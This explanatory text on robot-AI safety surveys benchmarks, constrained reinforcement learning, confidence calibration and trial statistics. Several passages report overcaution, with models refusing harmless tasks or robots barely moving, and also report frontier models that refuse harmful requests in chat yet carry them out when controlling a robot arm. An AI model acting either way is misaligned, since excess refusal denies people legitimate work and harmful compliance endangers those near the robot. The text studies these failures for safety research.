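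ASIMOV-Agentic tests the reasoning model in this supervisory role. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds that the tests include payload and reach limits and decisions about whether to stop or continue. If someone asks the cup robot to lift a full 25-litre pot, a model with information about the arm's payload limit should decline the call before the VLA starts to move the arm, because after that it can only interrupt the movement.

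Google DeepMind reports that ER 2 is its safest robotics model on two other tests, one on following safety constraints and one on detecting people nearby. In a demonstration, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed work only when the area was clear. The announcements describe these gains in words and charts and refer readers to a separate safety report for details. The gains seem specific to physical safety, since Google DeepMind (2026) says in the model card that ER 2 complies with the company's general content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does.

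Both announcements present ASIMOV-Agentic as a measurement. Neither reports that a wrongly approved call or a missed request for help became a training example, and neither attributes ER 2's gains to the post-training method from ASIMOV-2.0. The unsafe scenes that the Veo team found in generated video are also not documented as being used in training.

### Models that refuse in text and comply through an arm

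In late 2026, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun et al., 2026) reported that frontier models refused harmful instructions far less often when controlling a robot than when given the same instructions as text requests. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, keeps the model, task and objects fixed and changes only the interface, from text to direct control of a two-armed robot. In simulation, seven models refused 73 per cent of the text requests but only 19 per cent of the instructions when controlling the robot. Six of the models then ran 864 trials on a real robot, with a similar drop in refusals. Two of them, which had refused 76 and 100 per cent of the text requests, refused nothing in 201 real trials.

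Sun and colleagues divide the failures into four classes, and each calls for a different repair:

- In perceptual uncertainty, the model isn't sure what it sees. A better view or a question to the user could help.
- In a perception failure, it misidentifies the object, which calls for better visual training.
- In a reasoning failure, it sees the object but misses the danger. The ASIMOV training data address errors of this kind.
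- In an alignment failure, it has what it needs to recognise the harm and acts anyway, so more knowledge about hazards would probably change little.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, looked for the cause in the software around the model. In one widely used control program, every call to the model has to return a movement towards the user's goal, and no step checks whether the goal is acceptable. Grover ran GPT-6 Astra in this program on three household tasks with a hazard. The model never refused in 15 trials, and it completed the harmful action in four. A separate check before the robot acts would have stopped all 15 and flagged none of the harmless versions of the tasks. However, a check that catches only 82 per cent of such cases would still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 15, and three tasks cover very little of what happens in a home.

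*SayDo* (2026) also keeps the task fixed while changing how directly the model controls a robot, over 11,480 episodes. Three open-weight models carried out hazardous instructions far more often when they controlled the robot than when they only advised it, usually after pointing out the hazard themselves. But three closed-weight frontier models showed no such trend, whereas RoboHarm found a large drop among frontier models. The two studies use different tasks and control software, and if Grover is right about the control loop, the software could explain much of the disagreement. The closed models had other faults in *SayDo*, either giving in after a single reassurance or being too cautious about harmless tasks.

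These studies measured failures but did not train a model on them. Grover's check adds a constraint outside the model, so the model itself would behave the same way without it.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

To make the policy itself safer, a developer can put harm into the training objective. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each harmful event, but the developer would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the robot accepts the harm as a price worth paying, and if it is too large, the robot may stop doing the task. Constrained reinforcement learning asks the developer for a limit on harm instead:

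maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected task reward, C(π) is its expected cost, meaning the harm in an average rollout, and d is the limit. A common way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost into one objective with a multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to increase L. It also adjusts the multiplier after each round:

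new λ = max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. When harm exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so harm counts for more in the next round. When harm is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

Suppose a person's hands are resting on the table between the cup and the tray. The reward is 1 for delivering the cup, and the cost is 1 if the arm or the cup touches the hands.

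| Route | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the hands | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Around the hands | 0.85 | 0.01 |

With λ at zero, the policy takes the direct route. If the limit is 0.05 and η is 1, each round on that route adds 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 to λ, which reaches 0.60 after four rounds. The direct route then scores 0.95 − 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.83 and the route around the hands scores 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.844, so the policy switches to the route around the hands.

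The policy does not have to switch routes completely. If it takes the direct route in 21 per cent of rollouts, its expected cost is 0.21 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.01, or just under 0.05, and it earns more reward than a policy that always goes around. The best policy under this limit therefore still reaches over the person's hands about one time in five, because the limit restricts average harm without prohibiting the movement. To forbid the direct route, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.01 or block the movement in some other way.

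Zhang, Zhang, Ji and colleagues applied constrained reinforcement learning to VLA models in *SafeVLA* (2025). They deliberately elicited unsafe behaviour and trained the policy to reduce it. This required a simulator, because the policy has to cause harm many times before it learns to avoid it. Compared with the best earlier method, the cumulative cost of safety violations fell by 83.58 per cent, and task success was 3.85 per cent higher. Unlike the post-training in ASIMOV-2.0, this training changed the network that produces the movements. The results also show that improving safety need not reduce task performance, at least where the robot has a safe way to finish the task.

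*RedVLA* (April 2026) connects this kind of training to red-teaming. It searches for physical hazards in a VLA's behaviour and uses the resulting data to train a protection against them. Such a search could reveal hazards that the developer forgot to include in the cost function.

### Refusing too much

A cup robot that never moves would be the safest by most of these measures. In ASIMOV-2.0, a model that pointed at nothing would have a violation rate of zero, because the metric counts only points on forbidden objects. Some of the driving models in the earlier experiments avoided collisions by barely moving.

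Constrained training can produce the same result if the limit is too strict. The route around the hands has an expected cost of 0.01. If the developer sets the limit at 0.005, the best policy takes that route half the time and keeps the robot still the rest of the time, so its success rate falls to about 43 per cent. The multiplier enforces the limit as intended, but the robot is of little use, and its owner may well switch the constraint off.

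*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends reporting refusals, safely completed tasks, serious violations and excessive refusals as four separate scores. A model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and 60 per cent of harmless ones would look excellent on the refusal score alone. Including harmless requests in the test reveals the problem, much as the scenes without a pedestrian did for the driving models. The developer should also check whether the robot finds a safe way to do what the person wants, such as moving the hot coffee to the far side of the table instead of declining to touch it. In *SayDo*, models pursued safe alternatives about half as often in the robot simulator as in chat.

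### Harms that the cost function misses

Training can reduce only the harm that someone has defined and that the cost function detects. In the example above, the cost function counts touching the person's hands as harm, but not spilling coffee on their lap. A policy could reach zero cost by carrying the cup fast and high around the person, while spilling more often than before.

Injury reports help fill such gaps because they record accidents that an engineer might never think of. But emergency departments treat people, so their records leave out damage to property, such as a scorched worktop or a broken heirloom. The records also come from a world with very few household robots, so they probably include few cases of a child's fingers being trapped between two robot arms.

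A developer might use a language model to judge which rollouts were harmful. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an experiment in which such a judge missed nearly 83 per cent of unsafe trajectories, either by calling them safe or by identifying the wrong step as unsafe. If the cost function for the cup robot missed harm at that rate, a true cost of 0.20 on the direct route would appear as about 0.034. This is below the limit of 0.05, so λ would stay at zero and the policy would appear safe during training. A retest with the same judge would give the same result, just as a world model cannot reveal its own errors.

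### Rules that the action policy ignores

When a reasoning model supervises a VLA, a safety rule stated in words works only if the VLA's movements follow it. The reasoning model might tell the VLA to "carry the cup around the person's hands", but the VLA may still take its usual path to the tray, as in the tests with changed goals. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study which found that the movement model in such a hierarchy underused the plans it received.

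Refusing a call or stopping a movement is more dependable than adding a condition to an instruction, because neither requires the VLA to understand the rule. ASIMOV-Agentic tests these decisions. However, a supervisor that can only permit or stop a movement cannot make the VLA take the longer route around hands, so the VLA still needs training on that route, with demonstrations or a penalty for reaching over hands. Counterfactual pairs would suit this case, with each pair showing the same table with and without hands on it and a different correct path in each.

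An updated model also needs a new safety test with the robot moving. A change that improves grasping could weaken the response to a stop command, and text questions would not reveal that problem.

### Why physical safeguards stay separate

Reasoning models are also weak at timing. For the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, the model had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second in only 56 per cent of videos. Its average error was 0.75 seconds, in which an arm moving at one metre per second travels 75 centimetres.

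ER 2 is faster than its larger competitors, but many tests still give models time that a real robot would not have. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports results from RT-Safe, a simulated benchmark that runs the same routes with and without pausing while the models compute. With pauses, the models completed 19.8 per cent of the hard routes safely. Without pauses, they completed 0.7 per cent safely, and collisions rose by a factor of 12.3. The share of routes they completed, safely or not, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at task completion would have missed the danger.

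A simple monitor can react without interpreting the scene. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must halt when a person comes within half a metre. A distance sensor and a few lines of fixed code can enforce this every time the sensor detects someone, whatever the language model outputs. Users can't change the code's behaviour through a prompt, and retraining the VLA doesn't change it either. Engineers can also test the code separately against industrial safety standards for robots.

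Such a monitor does not check for allergies, hot stoves or what is in the cup, so it would let the robot serve peanuts to someone allergic to them as long as it kept a safe distance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* therefore combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes lie in different places. The comparison holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. If the semantic check and the stopping rule both rely on one camera, and steam from the coffee clouds its lens, both may miss the child at once.

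## Calibrating a robot's confidence with its failures

A distance sensor can stop the cup robot near a person, but it can't warn that the robot is about to drop the cup. To give that warning, the robot must estimate its own chance of success. Developers can use recorded failures to make this estimate more accurate, but that doesn't change how the robot moves. If it breaks the cup in three out of five attempts at a low table, it will keep failing at that rate until someone acts on the warning.

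### Measuring calibration on ten rollouts

Let C be the confidence a model reports, and let Y be 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c

Of all the rollouts that start with 80 per cent confidence, for example, 80 per cent then succeed.

Suppose the cup robot makes five attempts at an ordinary table with 90 per cent confidence, and four succeed. It makes five more at a low table with 70 per cent confidence, and two succeed. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups rollouts with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size:

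ECE = 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome of each rollout:

Brier = [4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 1 × (0.9 − 0)² + 2 × (0.7 − 1)² + 3 × (0.7 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.25

Lower is better for both. The table compares these reports with two alternatives for the same ten rollouts.

| Confidence at the ordinary table | Confidence at the low table | ECE | Brier score |
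|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.20 |

A robot that always reports 60 per cent confidence, its average success rate, has an ECE of zero, but its owner can't tell which table is risky. The Brier score improves when the confidence also separates likely successes from likely failures. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident failures more heavily. A failure adds 0.9 to the score at 60 per cent confidence and 4.6 at 99 per cent.

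### Reading confidence from action tokens

Like RT-1, OpenVLA picks a bin for each action number, and it gives every bin a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, took the probability of the chosen bin for each number and averaged them:

c = (1/D) Σ p(d)

Here D is the number of action dimensions and p(d) is the highest bin probability in dimension d. If p(d) is 0.7 for each of the six movement dimensions and 0.98 for the gripper, the confidence is 0.74.

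These probabilities describe the next action, not the whole task. Zollo and Zemel expected them to be related to task success because policies tend to succeed in familiar states, where they also give their chosen actions high probabilities. But a harmless movement may get a low probability because two neighbouring bins represent almost the same movement and split the probability between them. A robot that ignores its instruction may also give a high probability to reaching for the wrong object.

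The evaluation covered four VLA models on four LIBERO suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites, with 500 rollouts for each of the 22 combinations. The main comparison used the model's confidence before the robot moved. The ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. It was highest for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, where the model succeeded in 53 per cent of rollouts but had a confidence of roughly 90 per cent. UniVLA was underconfident on LIBERO-Spatial, with a success rate of 97 per cent and a confidence of about 80 per cent.

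For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the expected calibration error (ECE) was usually lower where the success rate was higher. UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern, possibly because their tokens stand for compressed actions instead of single directions of movement.

Calibration also depends on the rule for combining token probabilities. Taking the highest probability instead of the mean cut UniVLA's average ECE from 0.123 to 0.049. But each model's ECE then almost exactly equalled its failure rate, so the confidence must have been close to 100 per cent in every rollout. Such constant confidence gives a low ECE for a model that succeeds 96 per cent of the time, but it doesn't help identify the 4 per cent of rollouts that fail. The problem was visible in the negative log-likelihood, which rose from 0.276 to 0.589.

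### Why calibration gets worse late in a task

Zollo and Zemel also measured calibration at 100 stages of the rollout, for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six cases, the calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or rose back towards its starting value.

Halfway through the task, the robot has often reached the object, and a bad grip may show in the images. After an irreversible failure, the probabilities become misleading. If the arm has dropped the cup, the model may still assign a high probability to moving towards the tray, although the task can no longer succeed. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far kept lowering the Brier score, but the averages for failed rollouts stayed far too high, so the expected calibration error (ECE) generally got worse.

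The halfway point of a rollout is unknown until the rollout ends. LIBERO stops a successful rollout as soon as the task is complete but lets a failed one run to the time limit. The halfway point of a failure therefore tends to come later, when the failure may be easier to see, and this could account for some of the improvement.

### Prompt ensembles

Confidence also changes with the wording of the instruction, so Zollo and Zemel averaged it over several wordings. GPT-4o-mini reworded each instruction in 20 ways, and the VLA computed a confidence for each rewording from the same image. The robot carried out only the action for the original instruction.

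The last column of the table gives the Brier score for always reporting the true success rate s, which is s(1 − s).

| Model and suite | ECE, original | ECE, 20 wordings | Brier, original | Brier, 20 wordings | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
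| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

For OpenVLA on two suites, the ECE fell by about 40 per cent, but the Brier score fell by only 3 to 4 per cent. Averaging seems to have corrected the general level of confidence without making it much easier to identify the rollouts that would fail. Unfamiliar wordings probably lower a model's confidence by a similar amount in every rollout, which would help if the model is overconfident.

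In five of the six rows, a constant guess equal to the success rate would have had a better Brier score than the prompt ensemble. But a developer needs labelled rollouts to know the success rate, and a prompt ensemble works without them.

### Platt scaling for each direction of movement

Platt scaling uses recorded successes and failures to correct the confidence. It fits two numbers, α and β, in the curve

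g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

and chooses them to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the labelled rollouts. The failures are essential. If every recorded rollout had succeeded, the best fit would be a curve that reports almost 100 per cent whatever the original confidence.

Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve to each action dimension and then averaged the results:

corrected c = (1/D) Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(α(d) p(d) + β(d)))

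Suppose the cup robot's actions had only two dimensions, height and grip. The grip's probability is 0.98 at every table, and the height's is 0.9 at ordinary tables and 0.6 at low ones. The uncorrected average is 94 per cent at ordinary tables and 79 per cent at low ones, while the true success rates are 80 and 40 per cent. For the height, α = 6 and β = −4 turn the two probabilities into 80 and 40 per cent. The grip's probability is the same at both tables, so its curve gives the overall success rate of 60 per cent for each. The corrected averages are 70 and 50 per cent.

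Including the grip pulls both estimates towards 60 per cent, whereas a single curve fitted to the uncorrected averages could have matched 80 and 40 per cent exactly. Separate curves are more useful when the grip's probability varies for reasons unrelated to success, because the grip's curve is then flat and removes that variation.

In tests on MolmoAct and three versions of OpenVLA, the ECE was up to twice as high in some dimensions as in others. Separate curves for each dimension consistently gave a lower error than a single Platt curve and the other standard corrections, by almost 20 per cent in some cases. The researchers fitted the curves on a fifth of the 500 rollouts, tested them on the rest and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, a fifth of the rollouts includes only about 17 failures. All the rollouts came from simulated tasks much like those in the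 models' training data, so the method still needs testing on real robots and in unfamiliar scenes.

Prompt ensembles and Platt scaling do not change the robot's actions, so even with both corrections, OpenVLA would still fail in 17 per cent of rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial.

### SAFE and VLAConf: reading internal features

π0 and π0.5 generate continuous actions, so they have no action-token probabilities to average. Two methods use the network's internal features instead, as RoboART did with the policy's embedding.

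*SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) trains a small network to score a rollout's risk of failure, using features from the VLA's last layer recorded during successful and failed rollouts. Each rollout is labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. Training raises the score throughout failed rollouts and lowers it throughout successful ones. The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set by conformal prediction. The score ranks rollouts by risk but is not a calibrated probability of failure.

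*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains its scoring network on successful demonstrations only. Each demonstration step gets its own random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict that list from the VLA's features. If n steps have the same features, the best prediction is the average of their n lists, where most of the signs cancel. The expected mean square of the averaged numbers is 1/n, or 1 for a state seen once and 0.01 for a state seen 100 times. A high score therefore marks an unfamiliar state. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

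VLAConf uses failures only in its last step, when Platt scaling converts the score into a probability of success. In the comparison on π0.5, this step used 50 labelled rollouts per suite, only about five of which were failures.

#### Unseen tasks and shifted scenes

Gu and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the score separates failures from successes. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On tasks left out of the detector's training, the better version of SAFE averaged 78 per cent over four simulated tests, compared with 74 for the best alternative. For OpenVLA, it reached 73 per cent, while average token probability, which is similar to Zollo and Zemel's measure, reached only 52. On a real arm, with 10 tasks used for training, no method exceeded 64 per cent on the 3 unseen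 tasks.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on π0.5, halfway through rollouts on the standard LIBERO suites.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression on features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 73.1% |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 87.6% |

The constant guess had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), although it cannot identify any failures. VLAConf had the best Brier score and separated failures from successes most accurately.

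Some of VLAConf's lead may come from the step number, which its network receives as input. Huang and colleagues place a successful rollout's halfway point at half the time it took to complete. Failed rollouts run longer, so their halfway points come at later steps, and the step number can help tell them from successes. Gu and colleagues avoided this advantage in LIBERO by comparing all rollouts of a task at the same step. Before the robot moved, when every rollout was at the same step, VLAConf's average Brier score on π0.5 was 0.082. The success rate in those rollouts was 91.3 per cent, and predicting that rate every time would score about 0.079, which is slightly better.

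VLAConf also did well on the shifted scenes of LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. With OpenVLA-OFT, its Brier scores were 0.045 and 0.033, compared with 0.165 and 0.175 for a prompt ensemble. But the researchers refitted the Platt curve with labelled rollouts from each shifted suite. SAFE used no rollouts from its unseen tasks, so its test is closer to what a robot faces when first deployed somewhere new.

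VLAConf's results on real robots are weak. Over 151 rollouts, its Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.053 for placing a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always using each task's success rate as the confidence would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Huang and colleagues conclude that VLAConf's confidence remains informative on physical rollouts, but these scores do not show that it adds anything to the success rate.

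### Stopping, asking and handing over

A probability affects the outcome only if a person or a program acts on it. Suppose a broken cup counts as a loss of 10 units, and asking a person to do the task counts as a loss of 4. Asking loses less on average when the chance of failure exceeds 40 per cent, so the robot should ask when its confidence is below 60 per cent. In the ten-rollout example, the robot reports 70 per cent confidence at the low table, attempts the task all five times and breaks three cups, for a loss of 30. With a calibrated confidence of 40 per cent, it would ask all five times, for a loss of 20.

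Huang and colleagues tested a method on LIBERO-Goal in which an expert policy took over from π0.5 when confidence was low, for up to four short action sequences, then returned control. The expert helped in 10 per cent of the 300 rollouts, and success rose from 88.7 to 94.7 per cent. When the expert helped in a random 9 per cent of rollouts instead, success was 89.7 per cent. Helping in every rollout gave only 92.3 per cent, perhaps because a handover can disrupt an attempt that is going well. The researchers chose which rollouts to help after seeing each complete unassisted rollout, so a robot could not have used this procedure live.

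Asking for help, which ASIMOV-Agentic also tests, can mean asking what the person wants or asking them to take the controls. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that chooses between the two. The base policy is a diffusion policy, not a VLA. The system works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a world model predicts what the cameras would show after each.
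2. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words.
3. A second vision-language model, the verifier, gives each description a probability of matching the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option.
4. A conformal threshold removes the unlikely options. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take control.

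Suppose someone says "move the cup to a bin", and the table has one bin for clean cups and one for dirty cups. Both options should pass the threshold, so the robot asks which bin to use. If the person has already named the dirty bin and all ten sequences miss it, asking would not help, and the person has to guide the arm.

The verifier's raw probabilities are often too high. If all ten sequences put a block in the right-hand hole, the verifier tends to choose that hole, even if the person could have meant the left one. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list the person's possible intentions before it judges the options. They set the threshold with 80 labelled pairs of scene and instruction, aiming to include every correct option in at least 85 per cent of cases. The 85 per cent guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are accurate.

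The table gives success rates for the cup task on a real arm, with 20 trials for each kind of instruction.

| System | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 35% | 35% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated verifier that asks questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same, after training on human corrections | 90% | 80% |

Calibration and questions helped most with ambiguous instructions, where the uncalibrated verifier chose an action that failed in 8 of the 20 trials and the calibrated one did so in 2. The calibrated verifier also needed human control for only about 6 per cent of the steps in a rollout, counting each question as one step, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 per cent when disagreement between several copies of the policy triggered the request. Copies can disagree because there are several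 good ways to grasp a cup, so their disagreement is not always a reason to interrupt someone.

### Recalibrating after a repair

For the last row of the table, Yuan and colleagues trained a small additional network on the human corrections, which changed the actions the policy proposed, and then recalibrated the verifier. A targeted repair to a VLA can also change the actions it proposes, making recalibration necessary.

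Suppose a raw score of 0.7 at a low table means a 50 per cent chance of success, and the Platt curve correctly maps it to 50 per cent. After training on demonstrations at low tables, 80 per cent of rollouts with that score succeed, but the old curve still gives 50. Under the 60 per cent rule, the robot asks for help every time, with a penalty of 4, although carrying on would bring an average penalty of only 2. Forgetting causes a more dangerous error. If a score that used to mean 90 per cent success at opening a drawer now means 50, the old curve still gives 90, so the robot carries on when it should ask for help.

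Training can also change the scores. Behaviour cloning raises the probability of the recorded actions, so token-based confidence will probably rise in scenes like the new demonstrations, even if the success rate rises less. *SAFE* and VLAConf depend on internal features, which shift if training changes the layers that produce them. The developer may then have to retrain the scoring network as well as fit a new Platt curve.

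Recalibration requires new rollouts from the repaired policy, which fails less often if the repair succeeded. At a 95 per cent success rate, 100 rollouts contain about five failures, which is very little evidence for estimating when the robot is likely to fail.

None of these four studies reports, in its main results, calibration error before and after targeted post-training. Zollo and Zemel, Gu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues kept each policy's weights fixed while testing their confidence methods. Compressed versions of OpenVLA give a rough hint of how changing the weights might affect calibration, because compression rounds them slightly. On LIBERO-Object, the 4-bit version had an ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.060 for the full model, while its success rate was only three points lower. With 500 rollouts each, some of this difference could be due to chance.

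The cup trials by Yuan and colleagues come closer, although they count outcomes instead of measuring calibration error. Before the extra training, the calibrated system succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, asked for help correctly in 6 and unnecessarily in 1, and carried out a failing action in 3. After the training and recalibration, it succeeded in 34 and carried out a failing action in the other 6. The success rate rose, but the robot no longer asked for help in any of the trials that failed. Six failures are too few to show that its calibration got worse, and the main results do not include the retrained policy with its old calibration.

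## How to tell whether a repair worked

A handful of trials is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose the cup robot succeeds in one of five attempts at a low table before post-training and in four of five afterwards, the same counts as two of the driving models had on the electric van. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the training had no effect. Five successes can fall among ten trials in 252 ways, and in 52 of them one model gets at least four of the five. The two-sided p-value is 52/252, or about 0.21, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

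### Trials needed to detect an improvement

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For true success rates p₁ and p₂ with mean p̄, the number of trials per model that gives 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, the term in brackets is 1.93. Squaring it gives 3.72, and dividing that by 0.2² gives 93 trials per model.

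| Two true success rates | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 65% | 11 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |

*Physical AI* also gives 356 for the third row. With only 20 trials per model, the power to detect a rise from 50 to 70 per cent is about 25 per cent. The measured gap must reach about 30 points to be significant, so any study of that size that detected the 20-point improvement would overstate it.

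In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) say that evaluations usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting. They tested two VLA models, Octo and OpenVLA, 100 times each on placing a carrot on a plate. OpenVLA succeeded in 76 per cent of trials and Octo in 68 per cent, but none of their statistical tests could establish which was better. They estimate that if those were the true rates, evaluators would need to plan for about 500 trials per model to tell confidently.

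A single success rate is uncertain too. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that 90 per cent success in 70 rollouts is compatible with a true rate from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. With 1,030 rollouts, the range narrows to 88.0 to 91.8 per cent. These calculations assume independent trials. Ten attempts from one starting position tell us less about how the robot performs from other positions than one attempt from each of ten positions.

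### Stopping early and matching the starts

If 20 trials are inconclusive, a developer may be tempted to run 20 more and repeat the test. Each repetition is another opportunity for luck to produce a significant result, so false alarms become more frequent than the promised 5 per cent. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE, which runs the old and new models in pairs and updates a measure of evidence X after each pair:

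new X = X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

X starts at 1, and r₁ and r₀ are the new and old models' scores. The method sets ξ, a number between 0 and 1, before the pair's results are known. With ξ = 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new model succeeds and halved if only the old one does. Testing stops when X reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. If the new model is no better, X does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer checks.

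A sequential test saves the most trials when the two success rates are far apart. In the 2025 study, one saved version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 trials and another in 92 per cent of 50. The team's sequential test would have needed only 19 trials per version to detect that difference.

N-SCORE can also use partial credit for finishing some of a task's steps. On recorded real-robot trials of five long tasks, with 50 trials per policy on each task, the best test using only success and failure settled two of the five comparisons. With partial credit, N-SCORE settled four and needed 286 trials in total instead of 500. But a repair can raise a policy's partial credit without helping it complete more tasks. In Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy flipped a pancake in all 23 attempts but served it successfully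 in only 4.

Matching the starting positions can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose both versions of the cup robot start from the same 20 positions. The old version succeeds from 9 of them and the new version from 15, including the same 9. Fisher's test doesn't account for the matching and gives a p-value of about 0.11. McNemar's test, which *Physical AI* recommends for matched trials, uses only the six positions where the results differ. If the models were equally good, the probability of the same model succeeding in all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

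### Bad luck that looks like a repair

A developer looking for failures usually tests many conditions briefly and trains on the worst. Suppose the cup robot's true success rate is 50 per cent in every condition, and each condition gets four trials. On average, one condition in 16 has no successes and four in 16 have one. The developer selects these as failures, and they average 0.8 successes in four trials, or 20 per cent. If the developer retests them without any training, the average returns to 50 per cent, an apparent gain of 30 percentage points that statisticians call regression to the mean.

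The effect is smaller when the conditions differ in true difficulty. If the true success rate is 20 per cent in half of them and 80 per cent in the rest, the same selection picks mostly hard conditions, and their average rises from 13 to 22 per cent on a retest. Conditions that scored high by luck also tend to score lower on a retest. In the first example, those with three or four successes average 80 per cent at first and 50 per cent later, which a developer could mistake for forgetting.

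Let s be the first score in the selected conditions, E(s) its expected value given that selection, and p(old) and p(new) the models' true success rates there. The expected gain from comparing the new model with the first score is

p(new) − E(s) = [p(new) − p(old)] + [p(old) − E(s)]

The first bracket is the effect of the training, and the second is the effect of selecting unlucky results, which was 30 points in the example. Fresh trials of the old model have an expected score of p(old), so comparing the new model with them removes the second bracket. The developer should rerun the old model on the selected conditions alongside the new one, and leave the trials used for selection out of the comparison. RoboART's repair is less exposed to this error because RoboART used edited photographs, not trial results, to choose which conditions to train on.

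Evaluators also need to rerun the old model, because the laboratory may have changed since the first test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all 8 trials from the same starting positions. If they had tested only a repaired policy after the reorganisation, and it had succeeded in 5 of 8 trials, the repair would have looked useless compared with the original 13 of 20, even though it had probably helped a great deal.

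### How repeated repair wears out a benchmark

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of the cup robot, all with a true success rate of 70 per cent, and tests each in 50 rollouts. The best of the ten will score about 80 per cent on average, just by luck. If the developer keeps that version and repeats the process, luck will inflate the reported score again each time. Training can also become too narrow. Each round adds data for the scenes where the robot failed, until it handles those tables and cups well but others no better than before. LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks exposed this kind of narrowness.

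Developers use a development set to make decisions such as which failures to train on, which version to keep and when to stop. A held-out test set plays no part in those decisions. The winning version in the example would score about 70 per cent on the test set. But if the developer changes the training because of a poor test result, the test set has become a development set, and the developer will need new cases to test the next claim of improvement.

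NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark lets developers add tasks and retire old ones. This keeps it useful for longer, but scores from different versions are comparable only if someone also runs the old model on the new tasks.

### RoboArena's blind comparisons

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and instructions instead of using a fixed set of tasks. For each task, a central server assigned two policies without revealing which they were. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting conditions, scored their progress from 0 to 100 and chose the better one.

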